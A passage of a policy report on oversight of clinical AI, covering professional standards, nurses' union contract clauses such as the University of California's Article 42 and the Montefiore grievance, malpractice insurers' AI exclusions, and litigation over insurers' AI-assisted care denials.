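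Coombs and colleagues argue that records of testing, monitoring and corrective action show that an organisation took reasonable care. The same records could count against a hospital that watched its concordance rate fall for six months and did nothing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against monitoring, but a published standard makes that advice worse because failing to monitor is now easier to criticise.

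Accreditation could eventually give the parameter more force than a lawsuit could. ACR began accrediting mammography on a voluntary basis in 1987, and in 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory for US mammography facilities. No comparable law covers AI. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* reports that one of ACR's long-term aims for Assess-AI is to influence legislation on monitoring.

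### Other professional bodies

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents doctors in every specialty, so its policies are general. In June 2026 its delegates voted to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for AI that supports clinical decisions, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The standards are to cover how a tool cites its evidence, how developers validate it and how explainable it is. The policy commits the AMA to helping write checks, but hospitals can't yet test anything against it. The delegates were more specific about insurers' software, for which they want yearly reviews and audits after significant changes.

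Earlier AMA policy partly explains this vagueness. In it, the AMA says that specialty societies, clinical experts and informaticists should set the standards for AI in their own fields, as ACR has done. In the same policy, the AMA calls for a "qualified human", defined as a licensed physician, who can override AI in most medical decisions. This definition would exclude a nurse who responds to a sepsis alert.

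The AMA's governance toolkit is more practical. Henry (2025), in *Your organization has rolled out the health AI tool. What’s next?*, describes its eight steps for health care organisations, from making an executive accountable to setting up monitoring. The monitoring team should include at least a clinical champion, an administrative leader, and a data scientist or statistician who knows the tool. Whether a team meets this minimum can be tested, and ACR's parameter doesn't require a statistician. The toolkit also recommends regular audits of the tool's output, but each organisation has to decide what result would be bad enough to act on.

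Gold (2026), an AMA member, proposed a much more demanding check in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*. Hospital doctors would meet regularly, for example weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. An inspector could easily check whether a hospital did this. But if AI advised on 1,000 patients a month, even five minutes for each would take 83 hours of meetings. Reviewing every case of serious harm and a random sample of the rest would find many of the same problems in much less time.

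*From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* lists similar initiatives and proposals by several other radiology bodies, including the European Society of Radiology and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists. The Australasian college's ethical principles call for accountable governance of how AI performs in each hospital or practice, but almost any committee could claim to satisfy that principle. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' AI working group went further in *Beyond regulatory compliance* (2024), proposing independent benchmarking of products and clinical audit once they are in use. Benchmarking by someone other than the vendor or the buyer would provide an outside figure to compare local results with, which ACR's parameter lacks.

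The British Medical Association's 2024 principles on AI call for robust assessment of safety and effectiveness in clinical settings, and for involving staff and patients throughout development and implementation. The call for involvement is broader than anything in ACR's parameter, which gives patients no role. But the association doesn't say how many patients should be involved, which meetings they should attend or what vote they should have, so a hospital could claim to comply after a single consultation.

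The American Nurses Association's 2022 position statement on AI treats the technology as a supplement to a nurse's knowledge and skill, not a replacement for them. It builds on the association's code of ethics, under which nurses remain accountable for their practice even when a system fails. A nurse can use the statement to defend overriding an alert, but it doesn't entitle her to see the alert's test results or have the alert switched off, even though she would be accountable for how she responded to a faulty alert.

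## What say over AI have nurses' unions won in their contracts?

Unlike a professional body's position statement, a union contract can give nurses a right to see how an AI alert performed in testing, because the hospital has signed the contract and an arbitrator can enforce it. Nurses' unions have recently won clauses on AI from some of the largest US hospital groups. Most give nurses a say in decisions that management still makes.

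### How a US union gets a say

The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith with a union over wages, hours and other working conditions. State laws put similar duties on many public hospitals. Neither side has to agree to anything. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, a private hospital can usually put its last offer into effect, and the nurses can strike after giving ten days' notice.

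Some AI plainly affects working conditions. *The AI Bargaining Wave Is Hitting Healthcare. Are You Ready?* (2026), by LRI Online, a consultancy that advises employers on dealing with unions, warns hospitals that tools affecting workload, scheduling or job classification could trigger the duty to bargain. In 1997 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces that duty, ruled that Colgate-Palmolive should have bargained before installing hidden cameras at work. Software that grades a nurse's tone on the telephone is a similar form of monitoring.

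The accuracy of a sepsis alert is harder to bargain over, because a missed case harms the patient but does not change the nurse's pay or hours. A union that wants to bargain over the alert threshold would do better to focus on how many alerts each nurse must answer in a shift, or on discipline for overriding them. The law therefore gives unions more leverage over false alarms than over missed cases, although patients may care more about missed cases.

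Employers can make some business decisions alone, but they generally still have to bargain over the effects, such as layoffs and retraining.

A union can also demand information it needs to bargain or to decide whether the employer has broken the contract. In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld an order that a company tell a union where machinery leaving its factory was going and why. A nurses' union could use this right to request the results of testing an alert at its hospital, if it can explain why they matter to working conditions or to a clause in the contract. If the hospital objects that the results contain a vendor's trade secrets, the two sides have to look for an arrangement such as a confidentiality agreement. The right doesn't require a contract clause about AI, so many unions could use it now.

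The union enforces a signed contract by filing grievances, or formal complaints. If the union and the employer can't settle a grievance, an arbitrator whom both have accepted usually decides it.

Employers protect themselves with a management-rights clause, which lists decisions they can make without bargaining, usually including buying new equipment. In 2019 the National Labor Relations Board let employers rely on fairly general wording in these clauses, but in 2024 it returned to requiring a clear and unmistakable waiver of the union's right to bargain. Most contracts also ban strikes until they expire, so a union's best chance to win a say over AI comes when the contract is renegotiated, once every few years.

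### The University of California's Article 42

Cathy Kennedy, president of the California Nurses Association, told Healthcare Brew that staff nurses needed contract language giving them a say in any technology that came into the hospital. The association's contract with the University of California covers 25,000 nurses and runs from November 2025 to January 2030. Its Article 42 deals with new technology, including AI.

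Under the article, representatives of the Professional Practice Committee may take part in "the selection, design, building and validation processes" when the university is considering new technology that affects nursing care. The union can set up one of these committees, made up of union nurses, at each major medical centre. The committee's representatives are to recommend ways to make care with the new technology safer and more effective.

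The right to take part begins at selection, so nurses can object before the university has signed a purchase contract. If they joined only at validation, the university might already have spent the money.

But the representatives can only recommend, so the university can buy a sepsis alert even if every nurse on the committee opposes it. The article also doesn't define validation. It sets no sample size or pass mark and doesn't entitle the representatives to see the raw results, so a manager could invite them to a vendor's demonstration and count that as participation.

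Article 42 applies while the university is considering new technology and creates no duty to monitor the software afterwards. The nurses and the university could disagree about whether an update counts as new technology. If the university retrained its alert on recent patients, for example, it could call the work maintenance even if the nurses considered the retrained model new.

Article 7, on the committee's general work, partly fills the gap because it covers existing technology as well as new. The committee can ask for information, which the university should provide within 30 days "when practicable". It can also make written recommendations, which the chief nursing officer or a deputy must answer within 30 days. If nurses noticed that alerts had doubled, they could ask for the monthly figures and recommend a higher threshold. But if the university had never measured the alert's performance,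 Article 7 would not clearly require it to start.

The committee has little paid time. It has one member for every 100 nurses, and each member gets up to four paid hours a month. A medical centre with 2,000 union nurses would have 20 members and up to 80 paid hours a month, which also have to cover staffing, safety and the rest of the agenda. Article 42 adds no paid hours for validation, so reviewing 300 notes from an AI scribe would take about 30 of those hours, if the university let members use them that way.

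### What an arbitrator could enforce

Article 33 reserves to the university the right to introduce new methods, programs and equipment. The union can challenge such a decision only if it breaks an express term of the contract. Article 42 is an express term, and unlike the contract's rules on staffing, it has no exemption from arbitration. The likely results are these:

| What the university does | Could the union win? |
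|---|---|
| Buys a sepsis alert without involving the committee | Probably, because nurses have a right to take part in selection |
| Involves the nurses, then buys a product they opposed | No, because they can only recommend |
| Disciplines a nurse who overrode an alert on sound clinical grounds | Probably, because technology may not limit her clinical judgement |
| Never checks the alert after launch | Probably not, because no term requires it to |
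| Retrains the alert without involving the committee | Unclear, because the article doesn't define new technology |

Even a strong case would be slow. The nurses have 30 days to file a formal grievance, which then goes through a department review, a local review and the university president's office. If both sides use all the time that Articles 27 and 28 allow, the union appeals to arbitration about 175 days after the event. Setting a hearing date can take another 60 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days after the record closes to decide. The whole process can therefore take nearly nine months, or longer if the hearing date is far off, and the university doesn't have to switch the software off in the meantime.

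The remedy is also limited, because Article 28 lets the arbitrator restore the pay, benefits or rights that a nurse lost but not add to the contract. If the university suspended a nurse for an override, she could get her pay back. If it shut the committee out of validation, the arbitrator could order it to let the nurses in, but the software might already have been running on the wards for months. Nurses would get more from the clause by insisting on their seats at the start than by going to arbitration later.

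Under Article 37, both sides give up the right to bargain over any other subject until the contract ends, even one that neither had thought of when they signed. Article 35 bans strikes for the same period. If a new kind of AI arrives in 2028, the nurses will have to rely on Article 42 and the rest of the existing contract.

National Nurses United told members in *UC registered nurses ratify contract* (2025) that the contract guarantees nurses "a central role" in selecting, designing and validating technology. The university must let nurses take part, but how central their role is depends on managers, who can lawfully ignore everything the nurses recommend.

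### From a discussion to a veto

Clauses on AI differ a good deal in how much they let a union insist on.

| Type of clause | What the union can insist on | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Raising a concern at a meeting | Anything |
| Notice | Advance warning | Go ahead when the notice period ends |
| Consultation | A meeting about the effects | Go ahead after the meeting |
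| Committee seat | A permanent place on a joint body | Reject its recommendations |
| Part in validation | Helping to test the system before use | Deploy it despite the results |
| Protected override | Nurses' freedom to depart from its output | Keep the system running |
| Veto | No deployment without the union's consent | Negotiate, or give up the system |

One of the weakest agreements comes from outside health care. Harvard University rejected a union's proposed contract language on AI and agreed to a separate memo instead. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and allows the union to raise concerns at a joint committee. If a hospital signed a similar memo, it could truthfully announce an agreement on AI even though nurses had gained only a way to raise concerns.

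The California nurses' contract also has an article on subcontracting, which requires the university to give 90 days' notice before it first contracts out certain newly created operations that nurses might traditionally have staffed, if the subcontract is worth at least $1 million a year. The union can then ask for a meeting and for documents such as the bids the university requested. An AI service that took over some of this work for $900,000 a year would not require notice under this article.

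Kaiser Permanente has gone further with joint committees. In 2025 it reached an agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its nurses, technicians and other staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes more than 150 hours of talks in a group devoted to AI. The agreement creates a national task force with five members from each side. Kaiser will tell the task force about planned systems that affect several regions, and the task force can make recommendations and discuss tools for hiring or evaluating staff. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line workers and managers are also meant to suggest uses for AI.

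The two sides argued most about when to involve workers. The unions wanted workers to take part from the start, when the problem that AI might solve is being defined. Managers doubted that this was feasible, because some plans are confidential and many parts of Kaiser choose their own technology. The agreement leaves the task force to work out a process for involving staff early.

Kochan and colleagues call the result a landmark, but Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides before bargaining began, so he is partly judging his own idea. The report also lists as undecided how to ensure that management's five members of the task force include the executives who decide on technology spending. Without them, the task force could end up making recommendations to people who need someone else's approval to act.

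South Shore University Hospital on Long Island agreed in 2025 to a review of AI before use, according to LRI Online. The value of such a review depends heavily on whether the hospital has to wait for it to finish. If so, nurses can delay a product they distrust while they ask for better tests. Otherwise, they have roughly what the California nurses have.

Clauses that protect clinical judgement are common in the newest contracts. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh voted 99% in favour of authorising a strike in October 2026 and ratified a three-year contract 11 days later. Goldstein (2026) reports in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement. Protecting staffing ratios matters because, although a nurse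 can go against an alert's advice, she can't override a schedule that has left her ward short-staffed.

Nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan negotiated "guardrails" around AI in 2026, before the hospital had bought any AI for nurses' notes or diagnoses, according to Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026). James Walker, a nurse on the bargaining committee, worried about a blood pressure cuff that doesn't fit. If software enters the reading straight into the record and nobody checks the cuff, a wrong number could lead to a wrong decision. One advantage of bargaining before the purchase is that the hospital has no product to defend yet.

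Almost 15,000 nurses struck in New York City in January and February 2026. AJMC (2026) reported that the resulting contracts at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian all included safeguards against AI. Nurses at Montefiore and the Mount Sinai hospitals ratified theirs on February 11, according to *Nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai Hospital, and Mount Sinai Morningside and West* (2026), an announcement from their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA). About 4,200 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian voted down a first proposal and stayed on strike until later that month. NYSNA also announced a separate contract at NewYork-Presbyterian's Brooklyn Methodist Hospital, in which nurses won provisions to protect their clinical judgement.

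A clause that protects nurses who override an AI tool is easier to enforce than one that gives them a part in validating it. A nurse disciplined for ignoring an alert can show an arbitrator the date, the disciplinary letter and perhaps lost pay, while a nurse who took part in a poor validation has little evidence to present. But the right to override doesn't help when an alert fails to sound, and it protects only the patient that nurse is treating. A better alert threshold helps everyone on the ward, and nurses need a part in testing to change it.

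Contracts less often give unions a veto over AI. Penn State's Labor School keeps a collection of AI clauses from health care contracts, according to Penn State's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders*. LRI Online warns employers that the model language would require union approval before an AI tool goes live. Unions can also borrow from a University of California, Berkeley inventory of technology clauses in every industry, which draws on more than 175 agreements and is listed in the DAIR Institute's *Contract Language*.

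### The Montefiore dispute

The first public test of the New York clauses came within months. Montefiore employed 12 nurses in utilization review, checking that a patient's care was medically necessary and arguing that the insurer should pay for it. After the strike, the hospital brought in a service from the technology company Datavant. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12, told The Real News Network that the nurses thought it would help clear the backlog of cases from the strike. When the caseload returned to normal, managers told them to keep using it.

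On May 28 the hospital told all 12 nurses in writing that it would eliminate their jobs in 45 days, according to the Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI* (2026). The layoffs took effect in July.

The contract requires Montefiore to meet with the union to avoid the effects if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, according to Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*. It also bars the hospital from requiring nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

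In *THE BRONX NEEDS REAL NURSES, NOT AI!* (2026), NYSNA said the layoffs at Montefiore violated the contract. The union filed a grievance because the hospital had sent the letters without first meeting to discuss how to avoid the impact. Shuler wanted the hospital to stop the layoffs and keep a licensed nurse on the final review of each case.

Montefiore called the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and described the technology as a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Its executives also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause on AI may not apply, Hughes reports. Datavant describes itself on its website as an AI platform, according to The Real News Network, but that doesn't prove it uses AI for this job. Ajita Mathew, a Montefiore nurse, told the Bronx Times that managers had described someone clicking on the relevant parts of a patient's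 chart and sending them to the insurer. She couldn't tell whether a nurse or a machine would do this.

The hospital's answer is poor, whatever the software turns out to be. The hospital chose the supplier and gave it access to patients' records, so it should be able to find out what the service does. The union can use its right to information to ask, and employers generally have to make a reasonable effort to get relevant answers from their contractors. If ignorance were a defence, a hospital could avoid any clause on AI by outsourcing the work and not asking how the contractor does it.

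In December 2026, Labor Notes reported a second grievance. The nurses suspect that managers are doing some of the work that the contract reserves for union members, according to The Rupture Brief. If they are, the second grievance is stronger but the first is weaker, because the software has replaced less of what the nurses did. By early December, no ruling on either grievance had been reported.

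A win on the first grievance might not bring the jobs back. The clause requires Montefiore to meet the union, and an arbitrator who found a breach could order the meeting and perhaps some back pay. After the meeting, the hospital could still decide it didn't need the nurses. The provision on clinical judgement may not help either, because it protects nurses from having to follow AI in their work, and these nurses have lost their jobs.

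The union also says that patients will suffer because software will get complicated cases wrong. Montefiore could test this by comparing how often insurers refused to pay, and how often it got those refusals reversed, before and after July. The two provisions cover jobs and clinical judgement and do not require this comparison, so the union would have had to bargain for it separately.

The California contract would have avoided part of the argument, because Article 42 covers new technology in general and mentions AI only as an example. A union there wouldn't have to prove that a product was AI, but it would have to show that the product affected nursing care. The next dispute would probably be over Montefiore's description of its program as paperwork.

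A contract clause is much easier to enforce when it contains a number, as disputes over staffing show. An arbitrator awarded more than $270,000 to intensive care nurses at a NewYork-Presbyterian hospital because it had too few nurses on duty, according to *NewYork-Presbyterian pushes back on 2 legal wins for union* in Becker's Hospital Review. The contract set out how many nurses the unit needed, so the arbitrator could compare that number with how many were on duty. The hospital still asked a federal court to overturn the award, arguing that it had tried to hire and that the contract didn't allow such a remedy.

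A clause on AI could use numbers in the same way. It could require the hospital to tell the committee, every three months, the number of alerts per nurse per shift and the share of sepsis cases that the alert missed. If either figure passed an agreed limit, the hospital would have to suspend the alert. An arbitrator could then settle a dispute using only the hospital's figures and the contract. The clause should also require the hospital to get the information from its vendors, so that it couldn't claim not to have it, and to pay for the nurses' hours.

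### Employers' objections

Kaiser's managers stressed that they need to adopt AI quickly to compete and to serve patients well. Kochan and colleagues answer that leaving workers out often causes the delays that managers fear. That is plausible, since staff can ignore or work around a system they dislike, but a description of one negotiation can't show whether involving workers causes more delay than leaving them out. Nurses could do most of their review while the hospital runs its local acceptance tests, which it should run anyway. Giving the committee 30 days to comment on the test results would limit any further delay.

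Involving nurses early raises a reasonable worry about confidentiality, because a hospital comparing bids doesn't want one vendor to learn another's price. Hospitals already handle this by having doctors and outside consultants sign confidentiality agreements, and nurses can sign them too.

LRI Online argues that unions present AI as a danger to patients in order to win easy concessions and recruit members, as it says they did with staffing ratios. It adds that doctors like AI because it cuts the time they spend on notes. LRI sells advice to employers who want to resist unions, so it has as much reason to play down the risks as a union has to exaggerate them. The doctors' satisfaction is also mostly irrelevant to how AI affects nurses, because a doctor whose AI scribe saves an hour a day can be happy while a nurse in the same hospital answers false alarms or works a schedule written by software.

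Its suspicion about motives still has some basis. The Montefiore clause protects jobs as well as patients, and a union with a veto could block software that was safe but needed fewer nurses. A hospital could reduce that risk with two separate clauses, one covering layoffs and retraining and the other letting nurses object to a system only on testable grounds, such as missed cases or alarms per shift.

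Jenn Standfest, Munson's chief nursing officer, told Interlochen Public Radio that AI could reduce administrative work that contributes to burnout, and that the hospital wanted to use it where it made sense while respecting nurses' experience. Few nurses would object to that. A contract becomes useful when the hospital and its nurses disagree about where AI makes sense, but most US nurses have no union to negotiate one.

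## What can insurers require, and who checks the insurers' own AI?

Hospitals need cover for malpractice claims whether or not their nurses have a union, and a liability insurer can ask for checks on AI before it sells that cover. Liability insurers have a reason to ask, because they pay when patients win claims against a hospital, clinician or software maker, and faulty AI could lead to more claims. Health insurers pay for treatment and can save money if their own AI refuses to cover it, so somebody else needs to check that AI.

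### How a check becomes a condition of cover

A liability insurer has several ways to attach a check to a policy. For a sepsis alert, they might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Term | Example | If the hospital doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Application question | "Have you tested the alert on your own patients in the past year?" | Higher price or no cover; a false answer can void the policy |
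| Premium discount | 2% off for measuring sensitivity every three months | It loses the discount |
| Required control | Suspend the alert if sensitivity falls below 70% | The insurer may refuse a claim |
| Exclusion | No cover for harm caused by AI | Testing makes no difference to the cover |

Cyber insurers already enforce their application questions. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy, alleging that the company had wrongly said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, and the two sides then agreed to cancel it. A hospital that falsely says on its application that it monitors its alerts could lose its cover in the same way. The threat is strong, but carrying it out could hurt patients, because an injured patient would then have to collect compensation from the hospital's own funds.

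The malpractice insurers' trade association already publishes advice that insurers could easily turn into application questions. Buttell's *Establishing Healthcare AI Governance*, in the association's magazine, recommends a committee of clinical and administrative leaders, performance measures chosen in advance, and simulated tests by the staff who will use the system. It also recommends a central system for reporting AI problems, independent of department managers, which would help a nurse report problems with software their manager had championed. Buttell presents all this as good practice, not as a condition of cover, and lets each organisation set its own pass mark.

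Insurers are also unsure what their existing policies cover. ProAssurance, a large malpractice insurer, warned in a 2025 newsletter that policies written before AI may not adequately address errors that AI contributes to. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover these errors by default, which insurers call silent cover. This protects the hospital without requiring it to test the AI.

### Policies that exclude AI

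Some insurers are adding AI exclusions to policies that previously didn't mention AI. ISO, a company that drafts standard wording for US insurers, released three exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes libel and some invasions of privacy) from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury. The third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or completed work.

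The exclusions apply to systems that can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That clearly includes an AI scribe but probably not a sepsis alert that calculates a risk score, although an insurer's lawyer could argue that a score is a response.

These exclusions have a limited effect on hospitals because the ISO forms change general liability insurance, which covers accidents such as a visitor's fall, but not malpractice insurance, which covers injuries from treatment. If an AI scribe records the wrong dose and a patient is hurt, the hospital would normally claim on its malpractice policy.

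The exclusions could matter more to software makers. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion, which it calls absolute, for policies that include errors-and-omissions insurance. Software companies buy this insurance to cover mistakes in their work. A vendor may promise to compensate a hospital for harm caused by its product, but a small vendor without insurance for that harm may be unable to pay. Hospitals should therefore check what the vendor's insurance covers as well as what the vendor promises.

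One drafter of the ISO forms said he didn't know how many insurers had adopted the exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). He argued that without exclusions, some insurers would refuse to cover a customer at all. A lawyer told the magazine that no leading case had yet shown how courts would read them, and that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

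An AI exclusion gives a hospital a financial reason to be careful, since the hospital must pay for any harm itself. But it also removes the insurer's financial reason to check the AI, because the insurer no longer loses money when the AI fails.

### When a discount pays for monitoring

Suppose a hospital pays $2 million a year for malpractice insurance, and monitoring its AI properly would cost $60,000. (The numbers are invented.) A 3% discount on the premium would cover the monitoring.

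The insurer would struggle to offer that much. Suppose it expects to pay $1.4 million a year in claims against the hospital, with 5% of that, or $70,000, going to claims that involve AI. If monitoring cuts that $70,000 by 30%, the insurer saves $21,000, enough for a discount of about 1%. The hospital would still be $39,000 out of pocket. For the discount to cover the full cost of monitoring, claims involving AI would have to make up about 14% of what the insurer pays.

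Many large hospitals pay the first part of each claim themselves, so they would keep some of the savings and have more reason to monitor. The larger problem is that the insurer's calculation leaves out most of the harm. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Monitoring can therefore be well worth $60,000 for its benefit to patients, even if it doesn't save the insurer enough to justify a 3% discount.

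Insurers' interests could also distort the checks. A family may sue over a missed case of sepsis, but hardly anyone sues over a false alarm that kept a nurse from another patient. An insurer that set the alert threshold would therefore tend to prefer more alarms. Nurses' unions tend to prefer fewer, so neither should set the threshold alone.

### Too few claims, too late

To price a discount for monitoring AI, an insurer needs to know how much monitoring reduces claims. Suppose it covers 100 hospitals that monitor their AI and 100 that don't, and the hospitals that don't monitor have five AI claims a year in total. If monitoring halves claims, the insurer would need about ten years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Malpractice claims often take several years to settle, which adds to the wait, and the hospitals would probably have replaced the software by then.

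US doctors' malpractice payments have become much less frequent over three decades, but their average cost has risen, according to *Affordability and Availability of Medical Professional Liability Insurance Public Hearing*, a presentation by the malpractice insurer MCIC. With fewer, larger payments, a few expensive cases can hide any effect of better testing.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often have little ability or incentive to make their customers safer. AI in hospitals has most of the features their argument depends on.

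Claims files can be useful even when there are too few claims to set a price. In the 1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists began reviewing insurers' closed malpractice claims and found that many serious injuries came from breathing problems that better monitoring might have caught. Malpractice insurers could let medical and nursing bodies study AI claims in the same way. Over the next few years, this would probably improve safety more than a small premium discount would.

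Specialist AI insurance avoids some of the delay because it covers poor performance itself, so a claim doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit. Munich Re has sold this kind of cover since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both assess the AI before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with an audit standard and repeated tests. If such a policy paid out when an alert's sensitivity fell below 75%, somebody would have to measure the sensitivity on the hospital's own patients, and the insurer would learn within months whether it had priced the risk correctly.

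Insurers have made product testing work before. In 1894, William Merrill used money from fire insurers to set up a Chicago laboratory for testing electrical equipment, which later became Underwriters Laboratories. Many buyers and local inspectors eventually came to expect its mark. But unlike a lamp, which behaves much the same in any house as it did in the laboratory, a sepsis alert can pass a test in one hospital and fail in the next.

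### Paying for AI only with evidence

A health insurer can demand evidence by refusing to pay without it. In 2020 Medicare agreed to add up to $1,040 per patient for Viz.ai software that detects suspected strokes, after accepting evidence that the software sped up treatment. Medicare also pays for some new treatments only while hospitals collect data on how patients do. It could apply the same condition to AI, for instance by paying for a scan-reading tool only if the hospital sends the tool's results to a registry such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI.

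Health insurers can withhold payment only for AI that is billed separately, and hospitals rarely bill separately for tools such as sepsis alerts or AI scribes. To require hospitals to test all their AI, insurers would have to write the rule into their contracts with hospitals. Insurers that did so would be asked whether they test their own software.

### AI that helps decide who gets care

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of treatment before the patient receives it. In 2023 Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, made nearly 50 million of these decisions and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports these figures. Wendell Potter is a former insurance executive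 who now campaigns against the industry, but the numbers come from the health research group KFF. They cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved.

The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023.

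The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those appeals don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The low appeal rate isn't evidence of accuracy either, because some patients, such as a 91-year-old who has just broken a leg, may not be able to appeal.

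UnitedHealth says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, called it a guide to what care a patient might need and said coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, which is about five hours for an average stay of 20 days. If staff risked discipline for missing the target, as Potter also reports, the software could have determined most denials even if a doctor signed every one.

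In February 2025 the court dismissed several of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The outcome of those claims could therefore depend on who actually made the decisions, regardless of how accurate nH Predict was.

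The lawsuit has opened up records that no hospital or patient could have demanded. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. But it can withhold the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines, so the families may learn who had power over a denial but will find it hard to test the predictions.

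The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong.

No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict decided these cases. In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a September 2026 deadline for the families' expert evidence on whether they can sue on behalf of everyone affected.

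Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool. Cigna is defending a separate case over PxDx, a system that allegedly let its doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna has said that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it reviews claims after patients have been treated. The argument over what counts as AI resembles the one at Montefiore, but it shouldn't matter much here, because a doctor who spends one second on a claim hasn't reviewed it.

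### California's law on doctors' decisions

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, avoids that argument by covering algorithms and other software as well as AI. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. An insurer can't base the decision solely on data about a group of patients, which would rule out sending someone home just because similar people recovered in 19 days. Software may still approve care on its own.

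The law also requires insurers to review the software's performance periodically and to let state regulators inspect it. Like ACR's parameter, it sets no interval for reviews and no pass mark. It also doesn't specify how long a doctor must spend on a case or how often doctors should disagree with the software, although either figure would help a regulator spot doctors who approve the software's recommendations without properly reviewing them.

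SB 1120 would not have helped Lokken, even in California. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans' coverage decisions or employers that pay for their workers' care directly. Federal rules do require Medicare Advantage plans to consider each patient's circumstances, but enforcement is up to Medicare, which has itself begun using AI for prior authorisation. Its WISeR pilot pays technology companies a share of the savings for preventing care they judge wasteful. Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll the pilot back, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

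### What insurance regulators can see

US states regulate most private insurance. Their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which can write model rules but can't make a state adopt them. In its model bulletin of December 2023, the NAIC asks insurers to keep a written programme for governing AI, covering testing, oversight and software from vendors. By early 2026, 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin, according to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

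A written programme can be excellent on paper, so the NAIC has been developing a set of questions to help regulators examine what insurers do. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. The August draft, in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts:

| Part | What the regulator asks for |
|---|---|
| A | How many AI systems and models the insurer uses, and for what; prior authorisation has its own row |
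| B | Who governs them and how the insurer tests them |
| C | Details of high-risk models |
| D | The data that the models use |

Part B includes good questions about whether the people who tested a model were independent of those who built it, how the insurer finds and corrects errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the software. The answer about staff cuts could show whether enough doctors remain to review denials properly.

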